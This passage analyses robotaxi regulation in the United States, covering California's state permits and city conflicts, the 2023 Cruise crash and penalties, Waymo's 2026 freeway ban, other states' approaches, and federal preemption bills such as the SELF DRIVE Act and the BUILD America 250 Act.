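The 2024 vote supports the same conclusion. Robotaxis were already carrying passengers in other cities, but Nashville approved a cheaper, $3.1 billion plan, according to Planning Magazine's *Billions at Stake as Lawsuits Challenge Voter-Approved Transit Projects*. Americans for Prosperity had called the plan's cost "more reasonable" and said it would probably stay out of the campaign, according to WPLN's *As diverse local groups endorse Nashville’s transit referendum*.

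The opponents whom Accuardi names in 2018 were local businesspeople and conservative groups, none of them a developer of automated vehicles. Because of anonymous donations, money from such a company can't be ruled out, but nothing known about the campaign suggests there was any. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was developing self-driving cars, had written in 2016 that automation would probably make it sensible to shrink buses, and he often complained about public transit. He was not speaking about Nashville, but remarks like these made the opponents' forecast sound more plausible. In Seattle, Uber, which was developing automated vehicles, endorsed a rail measure whose opponents were citing that technology.

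## State and city decisions on robotaxis

Uber and Lyft had to persuade most state legislatures to take power away from cities. In California, the companies developing robotaxis (automated vehicles that carry paying passengers with no driver) benefited from an existing arrangement. Cities regulate taxis, but the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates limousines and other hired cars, and in 2013 it began regulating Uber and Lyft too. When robotaxis arrived, the commission treated them as hired cars. Robotaxis do much the same job as taxis, but California cities can't limit their number or fares.

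### California's two permits

A company needs approval from two state agencies before it can sell rides in a car with no driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive, and the commission decides whether the company may charge fares. There are normally four steps:

1. The DMV lets the company test cars with a trained person behind the wheel.
2. The DMV lets it test cars with nobody behind the wheel.
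3. The DMV issues a deployment permit, which covers particular areas, types of road and driving conditions.
4. The commission lets the company carry passengers for money.

State law requires the DMV to approve a deployment application once the company has finished the required testing and shown that its vehicles are safe, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance (2026). The commission collects quarterly reports on data including wheelchair-accessible rides and vehicle miles traveled, with or without passengers. Neither agency has to decide how many robotaxis a city's streets can hold.

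By July 2026 three companies had deployment permits from the DMV, but only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had the commission's permission to run a full commercial service. The two approvals can come months apart. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could drive, but it still needed the commission's approval to start service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). By then Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County.

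There is a good case for state control. Los Angeles County alone has 88 cities, and a robotaxi service could hardly work if each of them could set its own technical rules or refuse entry. The DMV also has more expertise in judging driving software than a city council. But a city that can't refuse robotaxis also can't decide how much street space they should take from buses, and its firefighters, police and transit drivers have to deal with cars that stop in the wrong place.

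### The San Francisco approvals of August 2023

San Francisco was the first place where this division of powers caused serious conflict. In June 2022 Cruise, which GM controlled, became the first company to sell driverless rides in the city, operating between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo applied that December for permission to charge fares too. It asked to run an unlimited number of cars on over 95 percent of the city's roads, Fortune (2023) reported.

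City officials asked the commission for "further restraint and demonstrated improved performance" before the companies expanded. They said robotaxis were a promising new way to travel but had disrupted traffic and transit. By August 2023, the fire department had recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work that year.

On August 10 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. In its resolution on Waymo, the commission acknowledged "continued and emerging challenges" with safety and data reporting but planned to address them through later rules. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted yes, had been a lawyer for Cruise before the governor appointed him. He said there was not yet enough data to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but that he believed the technology could make roads safer.

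Reynolds's old job is weak evidence of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Two other commissioners voted the same way, and a commission that wanted to encourage automated vehicles might well have approved the permits without him. However, the commission required city officials to show that robotaxis caused enough trouble to justify a delay, although the companies held most of the data.

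Within days of the vote, at least ten Cruise cars stopped outside a music festival and caused a traffic jam, according to Route Fifty's *AVs are coming, whether local officials like it or not* (2023). Cruise blamed an overloaded cell network. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and the company agreed.

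### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the curb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

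Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging, which the department learned about from another government agency. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video in several meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The firm found that the employees knew about the dragging, the most important fact, but did not mention it. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and it did not find that Cruise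 had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so its more favorable conclusions deserve some caution.

Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. The penalties were:

- $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency
- $500,000 in a criminal case in which Cruise admitted to filing a false report

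Together that is

$112,500 + $1,500,000 + $500,000 ≈ $2.1 million

or about 0.02 percent of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. The loss of the permits was much more serious. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The crash supports both sides of the argument about state control. The DMV acted within 22 days and effectively closed a company that it had let grow, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry had captured the regulator. But the DMV could judge the crash only from what Cruise gave it and what other officials happened to know. San Francisco, whose streets and emergency workers were involved, had issued no permit that it could suspend.

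### Attempts to give California's cities a say

In 2024, State Senator Dave Cortese, a San Jose Democrat, proposed requiring robotaxi services to get authorization from each city where they operated. His bill died in an Assembly committee. That year the legislature passed a milder law, AB 1777. Police had struggled to ticket cars with no driver, and the law let them send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car broke a traffic law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two stricter bills, one requiring companies to report more of their collisions and one requiring a human operator in heavy automated trucks.

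New state rules in April 2026 let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles must leave or avoid during an incident, according to Sierra Daily News. A company that ignores the order risks losing its permit, but only the state can revoke it.

Cortese introduced another bill in 2026, SB 1246, which dealt with what happens after a robotaxi breaks down. According to California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), the Service Employees International Union sponsored it, other unions and emergency workers supported it, and automated vehicle companies opposed it. The state's association of cities also supported it. The association's lobbyist, Conklin (2026), wrote in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies had no duty to send anyone when a car blocked a road, so local emergency workers could be left to deal with it.

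The bill required companies to have technicians who could go to a stalled car, and to warn local officials when a failure affected many cars at once. It also required remote drivers, who can steer a car from elsewhere, to be in the United States and hold a U.S. driver's license, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office.

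*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, argued that the bill imposed rigid methods when the state should judge companies by their results. The Assembly committee did not share the group's general view but had similar doubts about one provision. The July version required any contractor a company used to employ at least 50 technicians. The committee called the number "seemingly arbitrary," since a small towing firm nearby might clear the road sooner. It acknowledged that the rule would create jobs, which was probably part of the rule's appeal to unions.

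SB 1246 became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters. It allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when an automated vehicle obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, and its requirements for stronger operator support start in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). For a rough sense of scale, suppose a company providing a million rides a month received 100 of the largest penalties in one month. The cost would be

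100 × $10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1 a ride

The penalties would have little effect on a company whose robotaxis rarely blocked ambulances, which is reasonable, but they would give one whose robotaxis did so daily a reason to fix the problem. The law lets a city attorney sue when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, but it did not revive Cortese's original idea, and California cities cannot refuse a robotaxi service.

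### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

San Francisco continued to have problems with robotaxis after Cruise left. During a large power outage in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections across parts of the city. At a public hearing in March 2026, Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, said robotaxis sometimes traveled in a long line, and the rest would "turn into paperweights" if the first one did not know what to do.

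On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes after the show and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that some robotaxis in the city had also run out of battery and needed towing.

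Mayor Daniel Lurie had been one of Waymo's most prominent supporters and considered automated vehicles good for the local economy. After the fireworks he wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." He wanted companies to prove that their cars could handle big crowds and sudden changes in traffic before they could operate. Waymo answered that its service had worked well during other major events, including World Cup games.

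Lurie's request was narrow and probably justified. Ten stopped cars can do more harm at a fireworks show than on an ordinary evening, and the December outage had already shown that many robotaxis could fail at the same time for the same reason, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. But the mayor had no power to enforce the request. Later that month he supported a bill in Congress to set national standards for how automated vehicles behave around emergency workers. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) described some residents as starting to sour on the cars.

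### What lobbying achieved in San Francisco

The city does control its airport and the use of some streets, and Waymo concentrated its local lobbying on both. San Francisco requires paid lobbyists to report each contact with an official. Waymo reported 678 contacts in 2025, more than any other organization and about a sixth of the city's total, according to Mission Local (2026). More than 70 percent were about permission to operate at San Francisco International Airport, and over 410 were with the airport's director. Another 43 were about Market Street, a downtown street that the city had partly closed to private cars in 2020.

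San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, let Waymo's cars onto Market Street in 2025, and the city's airport approved the company's passenger service in January 2026 (SFO 2026). In return for an earlier airport permit, Waymo had agreed to share some data with the city and not to carry commercial goods on airport property (Mission Local 2025). The ban on goods also protected delivery drivers there from competition from Waymo. The city could get these concessions because it owned the airport, but it had no such leverage over the company on ordinary streets.

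The lobbying probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, since the mayor already wanted more robotaxis and passengers wanted rides to the airport. The Market Street decision matters more for transport policy because it gave a private car service access to a street where the city had prioritized buses, bicycles and pedestrians.

Waymo spent little on this lobbying, and its spending fell as the number of contacts grew, because the company relied more on its own staff than on outside firms.

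| Waymo's lobbying in San Francisco | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with officials | about 379 | 678 |
| Spending | $129,659 | $90,605 |
| Spending per contact | about $342 | about $134 |

Spending is a poor measure of a company's access. The Teamsters and Uber each spent more in San Francisco than Waymo did. The union more than doubled its contacts in 2025 and successfully opposed a Tesla charging station for automated vehicles and a test site for delivery drones. Its spokesman compared the increase to an environmental group becoming more active when an oil company wants to build a refinery nearby.

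Waymo spent much more in Washington. It paid over $1 million for federal lobbying between April and June 2026, more than double what it had spent a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). That is at least

$1,000,000 ÷ $90,605 ≈ 11

times its San Francisco spending for the whole of 2025, in three months. Uber spent nearly as much, and both were far ahead of Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. But Uber and Waymo wanted different things. Waymo sought a faster route to fully driverless service, and Uber, which still depended on millions of human drivers, argued for a staggered introduction. Uber also offered Waymo's cars through its app in some cities, so it was both a partner and a rival. An argument that treats "the industry" as a single lobby would miss this, just as it would miss the truckers who fought the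 highway bill in 1955.

### San Diego's resolution

Opposition to Waymo in San Diego began before the company carried any passengers there. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that in November 2025, two weeks after Waymo announced it was coming, the taxi committee of the region's transit agency voted to recommend that the agency oppose the company before both state regulators. Taxi owners and drivers had an interest in keeping out a competitor, as street railways did when they fought the jitneys a century earlier.

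On September 14, 2026, the San Diego City Council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars could operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Transportation workers and labor leaders campaigned with two council members for local control (KPBS, *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026) described the debate as one over who controls the streets.

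The resolution was a request to the state and restricted no one. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transportation officials repeated the demand in November, after an incident at a San Diego trolley station and the state's order keeping Waymo off freeways. Concerns about jobs and safety are difficult to separate in this campaign, but the unanimous vote suggests that the demand for local control reached well beyond taxi drivers.

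### The freeway order of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after several years of testing. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The company paused freeway service in several cities, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to correct the problem. It later resumed freeway service.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic behind them. Another motorist's video of the attempt spread widely.

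The DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation on November 11 and announced the decision on November 17. It did this by adding a restriction to the company's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department found that the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV's spokesman said the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed earlier incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

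Waymo noted that the November incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, but kept running on ordinary streets. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company planned to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), freeway rides had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of Waymo's 13 operating areas by the company's count. The California order thus led Waymo to stop freeway rides in Texas, Arizona and Florida, where no regulator had required it to.

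The DMV was concerned about one dangerous mistake that Waymo had already tried to correct. Waymo's best defense is that its cars have fewer serious crashes on average than human drivers do, but this does not address the risk that mistake poses to construction workers standing behind cones.

To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order has no end date, and the DMV had not announced lifting it by early December 2026.

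The DMV acted against the state's leading robotaxi company six days after the Burlingame incident, much faster than it had acted against Cruise. This is the best evidence that California's regulator is willing to restrict the industry on safety. It is much weaker evidence on the questions cities wanted to decide, such as how many robotaxis should be on their streets.

### New York, Washington, Illinois and Virginia

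Driverless cars were legal in about half the country by March 2026, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026). Some state laws did not mention driverless cars, so companies and officials argued over what was allowed. New York and the District of Columbia still required a person behind the wheel.

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed letting companies apply to run limited robotaxi services outside New York City, in places where they could show local support. Waymo supported the proposal. Unions representing taxi drivers and transit workers opposed it even though it excluded the city, where most of the state's taxi drivers work. They may have expected the state to extend the rule there later. Hochul withdrew the proposal in February, and her office said it didn't have enough support in the legislature.

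Unlike San Francisco, New York City issues its own permits for testing automated vehicles. In August 2025 it let Waymo test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn with a specialist at the wheel. A company that wants to operate there has to deal with both the state and the city.

In Washington, the D.C. Council acts as both state legislature and city council, so a company that the city refuses has no state government to turn to. Waymo announced in 2025 that it planned to open there in 2026, but a bill to allow driverless cars stalled in the council. The company then asked residents to contact their officials in support of the bill. Uber had used the same tactic through its app, but its passengers were defending a service they already used. Because Waymo had obeyed the law, it had to ask residents to demand a service they had never tried, which gave it little bargaining power.

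Illinois and Virginia sought a middle course between approving and refusing robotaxis. Illinois legislators considered a limited pilot and a study of how robotaxis would affect public transit, and Virginia gave the question to a work group. A pilot can produce evidence that other cities' experience cannot, particularly about local buses and trains. But a study can also put off a decision that would anger either the companies or the unions, and each side can safely wait only if it expects the result to favor it.

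By March 2026, city officials in Boston and Seattle were proposing ordinances that would prohibit automated vehicles. States could override such ordinances, as Texas did with Austin's rules for Uber and Lyft.

### Texas and Arizona

A 2017 Texas law let automated vehicles operate without a human driver and barred cities from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on them. Cities once used streetcar franchises to set fares and get streets paved, but Texas cities can't impose similar terms on robotaxi companies.

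Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. A group of Democratic legislators had asked it to wait until September, when a new state law on automated vehicles would take effect, but nothing required it to. The law made companies get state authorization before running commercial driverless vehicles, but it left cities with no authority over these vehicles.

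Later the same year, the Austin school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. It asked the company to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined but recalled its software to fix the problem. The district could report the violations to federal investigators, but neither it nor the city could keep the cars off the streets for those two hours a day.

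Arizona's policy on self-driving cars came more from its governor than from its legislature. In 2015, Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing of the cars. In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed them. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, well before it could sell such rides in San Francisco.

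In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, while the safety driver was looking away. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Arizona had few rules, but it stopped Uber as quickly as California later stopped Waymo's freeway service. But Arizona had attracted Uber partly by not requiring the permit that California did, and Ducey acted only after a death, fifteen months after California's regulator had raised the issue.

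## Federal bills to override state rules on automated vehicles

Uber could move its test cars from California to Arizona in 2016 because each state set its own rules. Since 2017, members of Congress have proposed replacing some of those state rules with federal ones. Carmakers and robotaxi companies have supported the idea, but no such bill had become law by mid-November 2026.

### Who regulates a car with no driver

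The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that fined Cruise, sets vehicle safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. Once NHTSA has set a standard, a state can't impose a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws, and cities add rules for their own streets.

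State officials generally accept this division. AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, wants vehicle design to remain a "federal obligation" and states and localities to remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

Software that drives a car is part of the vehicle, so its performance looks like a federal matter, but it is also the driver, and states have always decided who is fit to drive. NHTSA has no standard for how well software drives, and states such as California have filled the gap with their own permits. In a June 2026 proposal on brakes, NHTSA kept its required stopping distances but called it "an independent question" whether the software brakes at the right moment, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech (2026).

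The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) already limits the hours of truck drivers who work across state lines and sets other rules for them, so a federal rule for driverless trucks would take less authority from the states than one for driverless cars.

### Exemptions and the 2017 House bill

Some NHTSA standards assume that a person is driving, so a manufacturer needs an exemption to sell, for example, a vehicle without a brake pedal. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standard.

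Amazon's Zoox applied in September 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards, because its vehicles have no manual controls. More than a hundred people and groups commented. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability organizations supported the request, and labor unions criticized it. NHTSA had not decided by late June 2026. Waymo has avoided the need for such an exemption by using cars with ordinary controls.

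The law also limits how many exempt vehicles each company can make, and members of both parties have tried to raise the limit. The table draws on Insurance Journal (2017) and Insurance Journal (2023).

| Law or proposal | Limit for each manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Current law | 2,500 a year |
| House bill, 2017 | 25,000 in the first year, rising to 100,000 a year over three years |
| Bob Latta, Republican of Ohio, 2023 | 100,000 within four years |
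| Debbie Dingell, Democrat of Michigan, 2023 | 80,000 over eight years |

The 2017 bill would also have barred states from blocking automated vehicles. GM and Waymo were among the companies pushing for federal rules, while some consumer groups wanted more safeguards. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in July, and the full House passed it in September without a recorded vote.

The House bill failed in the Senate, where a similar bill cleared a committee in October 2017 but never reached a floor vote. Several Democratic senators objected that it would displace state safety rules even if NHTSA never wrote federal ones. Trial lawyers wanted the bill to bar companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. Opposition grew after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. Latta and Dingell tried again in 2020 and 2021 and failed both times, according to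 Smart Cities Dive (2026).

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Latta and Dingell released a new draft in January 2026, and Latta introduced it in February as H.R. 7390. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) has four main parts.

**The safety case.** A company could not sell an automated vehicle until it had developed a safety case, a set of claims, arguments and evidence supporting its conclusion that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe the hardware, the software and the conditions in which the system can drive. It would also have to explain how the vehicle:

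- detects pedestrians and cyclists
- responds to emergency vehicles and school buses
- obeys state and local traffic laws
- comes to a safe stop when it can't continue

The company would judge its own safety case, and NHTSA would see it only on request. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the lack of routine submission. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to turn the requirement into a formal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress.

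Carmakers already certify their own brakes, and anyone with a test track can check the stopping distance. "Unreasonable risk" is harder to check because it has no numerical definition.

**Crash data repository.** Companies would report serious crashes and the miles their vehicles had driven to a national database. State agencies could see the crash reports, subject to rules protecting confidential business information. The database would replace NHTSA's current reporting order, and states and cities could no longer require their own reports of the same crashes.

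A company would have 30 days to report a crash, or 10 days after learning of it, whichever was later. On that timetable, Cruise's report on its 2023 crash might not have been due when California suspended its permits. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more data on cars that stop unexpectedly and get in the way of emergency workers. The database would include such incidents only if they also involved a serious crash.

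**Manual controls.** Under the bill, NHTSA could not require a steering wheel or pedals in a vehicle that only software drives, as long as a passenger could order it to stop safely and then get out. Most companies would therefore no longer need an exemption for missing controls, so the bill sets no new number for exemptions. It would also let NHTSA allow limited paid service with test vehicles that don't meet the agency's standards.

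A state or city could not keep any law that "prohibits in whole or in part" a manufacturer from making, selling or importing an automated vehicle, or from "introducing or delivering for introduction into interstate commerce" such a vehicle. This protection would apply once the manufacturer had developed a safety case, which NHTSA would not have to approve or read.

Under the bill, states and cities would keep powers including traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety inspections, insurance and "congestion management." People injured in a crash could still sue, which weakens the argument in the Washington Examiner column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) that the injury-law industry is the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Unions and safety groups also had objections.

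### The 12 to 11 vote

On February 10, 2026, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full committee. Some news reports described this as a full committee vote, but Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as a subcommittee vote.

Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. She said safety had to come first and that she still expected Congress to pass a bill both parties could support. Smart Cities Dive attributed the no votes to concern about preemption and weak data reporting. Dingell had said in January that some groups were still unhappy with the draft, and unions were resisting it. She probably withdrew because the final text had not satisfied these groups and unions. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also said the bill needed more time.

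### Trucks and buses in the BUILD America 250 Act

Another House committee did reach agreement on automated heavy vehicles. On May 22, 2026, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a $580 billion bill to fund roads, transit and rail for five years. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill contained the first federal framework for automated trucks and buses. The framework covers vehicles that weigh at least 10,001 pounds or carry many passengers or hazardous materials, so it leaves out most robotaxis.

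The truck maker would also write its own safety case, but to a stricter test than the one in the SELF DRIVE Act. It would have to support the conclusion that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Other provisions include:

- A person must be on board any vehicle that mainly carries children or that carries hazardous materials requiring warning signs.
- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold the proper license, and the time they spend monitoring vehicles counts toward legal limits on driving hours.
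- The manufacturer of a fully automated truck normally takes on the legal duties of a driver.
- A committee that includes labor, industry and safety advocates advises on further rules.

The framework would not require a person on board city buses, although the Transportation Department could add requirements for public transit. Driverless buses could save transit agencies a lot of money, but the framework covers vehicles in interstate commerce, and most city buses never leave their state.

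The bill's preemption is narrow. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a law firm's analysis, FMCSA can already override a state rule on truck safety that goes beyond the federal one. It must first find that the state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. The bill would clarify that this power covers automated trucks. FMCSA has rarely used the power, and companies can't sue to enforce it themselves. The best-known case was in 2018, when the agency overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by deferring to the agency's reading of the law, which courts no longer have to do.

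The 62 to 2 vote is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would support broad preemption for robotaxis, because members of both parties also wanted the highway money and the automated vehicle provisions were a small part of the bill. *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* (Marquette, 2026) reports that large trucking firms praised the provisions but an advocate for smaller operators objected. Truckers had also split along these lines during the highway debates of the early 1950s.

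The bill's funding provisions would probably affect public transit more than its software rules would. Critics say it would cut guaranteed funding for transit, rail, and pedestrian and cyclist safety projects while raising it for highways. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports a Georgetown Climate Center projection that the bill's policies would lead to more than 1,050 additional crash deaths a year. The projection depends on how states spend the money. Wilson's outlet, Streetsblog, generally favors transit over road building.

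### After the September 30 deadline

The existing transportation law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The House postponed its vote on the new bill, and the Senate version fell behind because several committees had to write parts of it. Congress instead passed a short extension, which the Senate approved 90 to 6 on August 8 and the House approved 370 to 48 on September 1, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) by APTA, the public transit industry's association.

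The extension lasts until December 11, 2026. It leaves out $4.25 billion a year in special transit funding, which APTA counts as a 20 percent cut. That implies total federal transit funding of about

$4.25 billion ÷ 0.20 ≈ $21 billion a year

before the cut. Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, reported that the extension left highway programs untouched.

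After Democrats won control of the House in November, Transportation for America, a group that wants less emphasis on highways, asked them to abandon the BUILD America 250 Act. Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat likely to lead the committee, had introduced the bill with the committee's Republican chairman. Larsen said he would not start from scratch because there wasn't time.

The SELF DRIVE Act had made less progress. As of June, there had been no recorded action on it since the subcommittee vote, and the committee had passed a separate vehicle safety bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* called it unlikely that Congress would pass rules for automated passenger cars in its current session, partly because neither party had a clear position on jobs or preemption. Any bill that doesn't pass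 before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

### The Transportation Department and Elon Musk

The Transportation Department has been changing the rules without waiting for Congress. Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for automated vehicles in April 2025, and in the first half of 2026 NHTSA made four proposals to adapt old standards. Vehicles without manual controls would not need a gear display, windshield wipers or a defroster, and their tire label could be somewhere other than the "driver's side." In June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand or foot brake control.

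New safety rules are coming more slowly. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would seek comments on what driving skills software must have and how to test them (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In September the department published a national strategy that promised the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles, but the strategy created no binding obligations (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

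In June NHTSA also withdrew a Biden administration proposal for a voluntary oversight program, partly because companies had suggested few would join. The next month Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws," according to Holland & Knight (2026). Companies would have a much stronger reason to join a program that could free them from state rules. Duffy also asked Congress to lift caps on deployment and require companies to manage safety systematically and share data nationally.

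Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had unusual access to the second Trump administration. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and led the administration's cost-cutting effort until May 2025, while NHTSA was investigating Tesla's driving software. In October 2024 he told investors that he would use a government role to push for a single federal approval process for automated vehicles.

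The brake proposal would help Tesla, whose Cybercab is designed to have no pedals or steering wheel. When NHTSA proposed further equipment changes in October, Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, wrote that only Tesla had a car with no steering wheel, but Zoox's vehicles have none either. NHTSA had also begun adapting its crash protection standards to such vehicles in 2022, under President Biden. The agency would probably have proposed many of these changes without Musk, though perhaps more slowly. His intentions are clear from his own words, but there is no good evidence that he caused any particular rule.

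### Who lobbied for a national rule

An industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act despite union resistance, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Tesla and Honda publicly supported the bill. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association also backed provisions on automated trucks from Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican.

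Both bills were before Congress in the spring of 2026, when Waymo's spending on federal lobbying passed $1 million, a total that covers every issue it lobbied on. Tesla spent far less but stood to gain more than Waymo from the brake proposal, so lobbying totals don't reliably show who benefits from federal rules.

The companies' spending did not get the SELF DRIVE Act through its committee. Unions and safety groups could stop it by persuading a few Democrats, because its supporters wanted votes from both parties.

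### Which local rules would survive

Supporters of a national rule argue that companies can't build a different vehicle for every state. This is convincing for equipment, which is why NHTSA sets vehicle standards, and for trucks, which may cross several states in a day. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transportation department, also called for integrated federal and state frameworks.

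The argument is weaker for robotaxis, which stay within one urban area. Waymo built its large California service under that state's permits, without a national law. State and city rules have kept it from opening in New York City and Washington, but the obstacle there has been officials' opposition to driverless cars, not inconsistent standards. Yet Congress has considered broader preemption for robotaxis than for trucks.

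In written testimony to the House subcommittee, Brooks (2026) objected to the "elimination of accountability to state and local governments." He was discussing the January draft, but the bill Latta introduced protects a good deal of local authority. The table gives the most likely reading of H.R. 7390, which no court has interpreted.

| State or local rule | Under the bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
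| Keeping all private cars, including robotaxis, out of a bus lane | Survives | Traffic law |
| Fines for blocking an ambulance | Probably survives | Traffic law |
| Required reports on stalled cars | Probably survives | The reporting ban covers only crashes |
| Required reports on serious crashes | Ends | Only the federal database could require them |
| Limit on the number of robotaxis downtown | Unclear | Congestion management, but perhaps also a partial ban |
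| California's deployment permit | Unclear | The state could refuse a vehicle that has a safety case |
| Ban on driverless cars, or a required human driver | Probably ends | Prohibits the vehicle "in whole or in part" |

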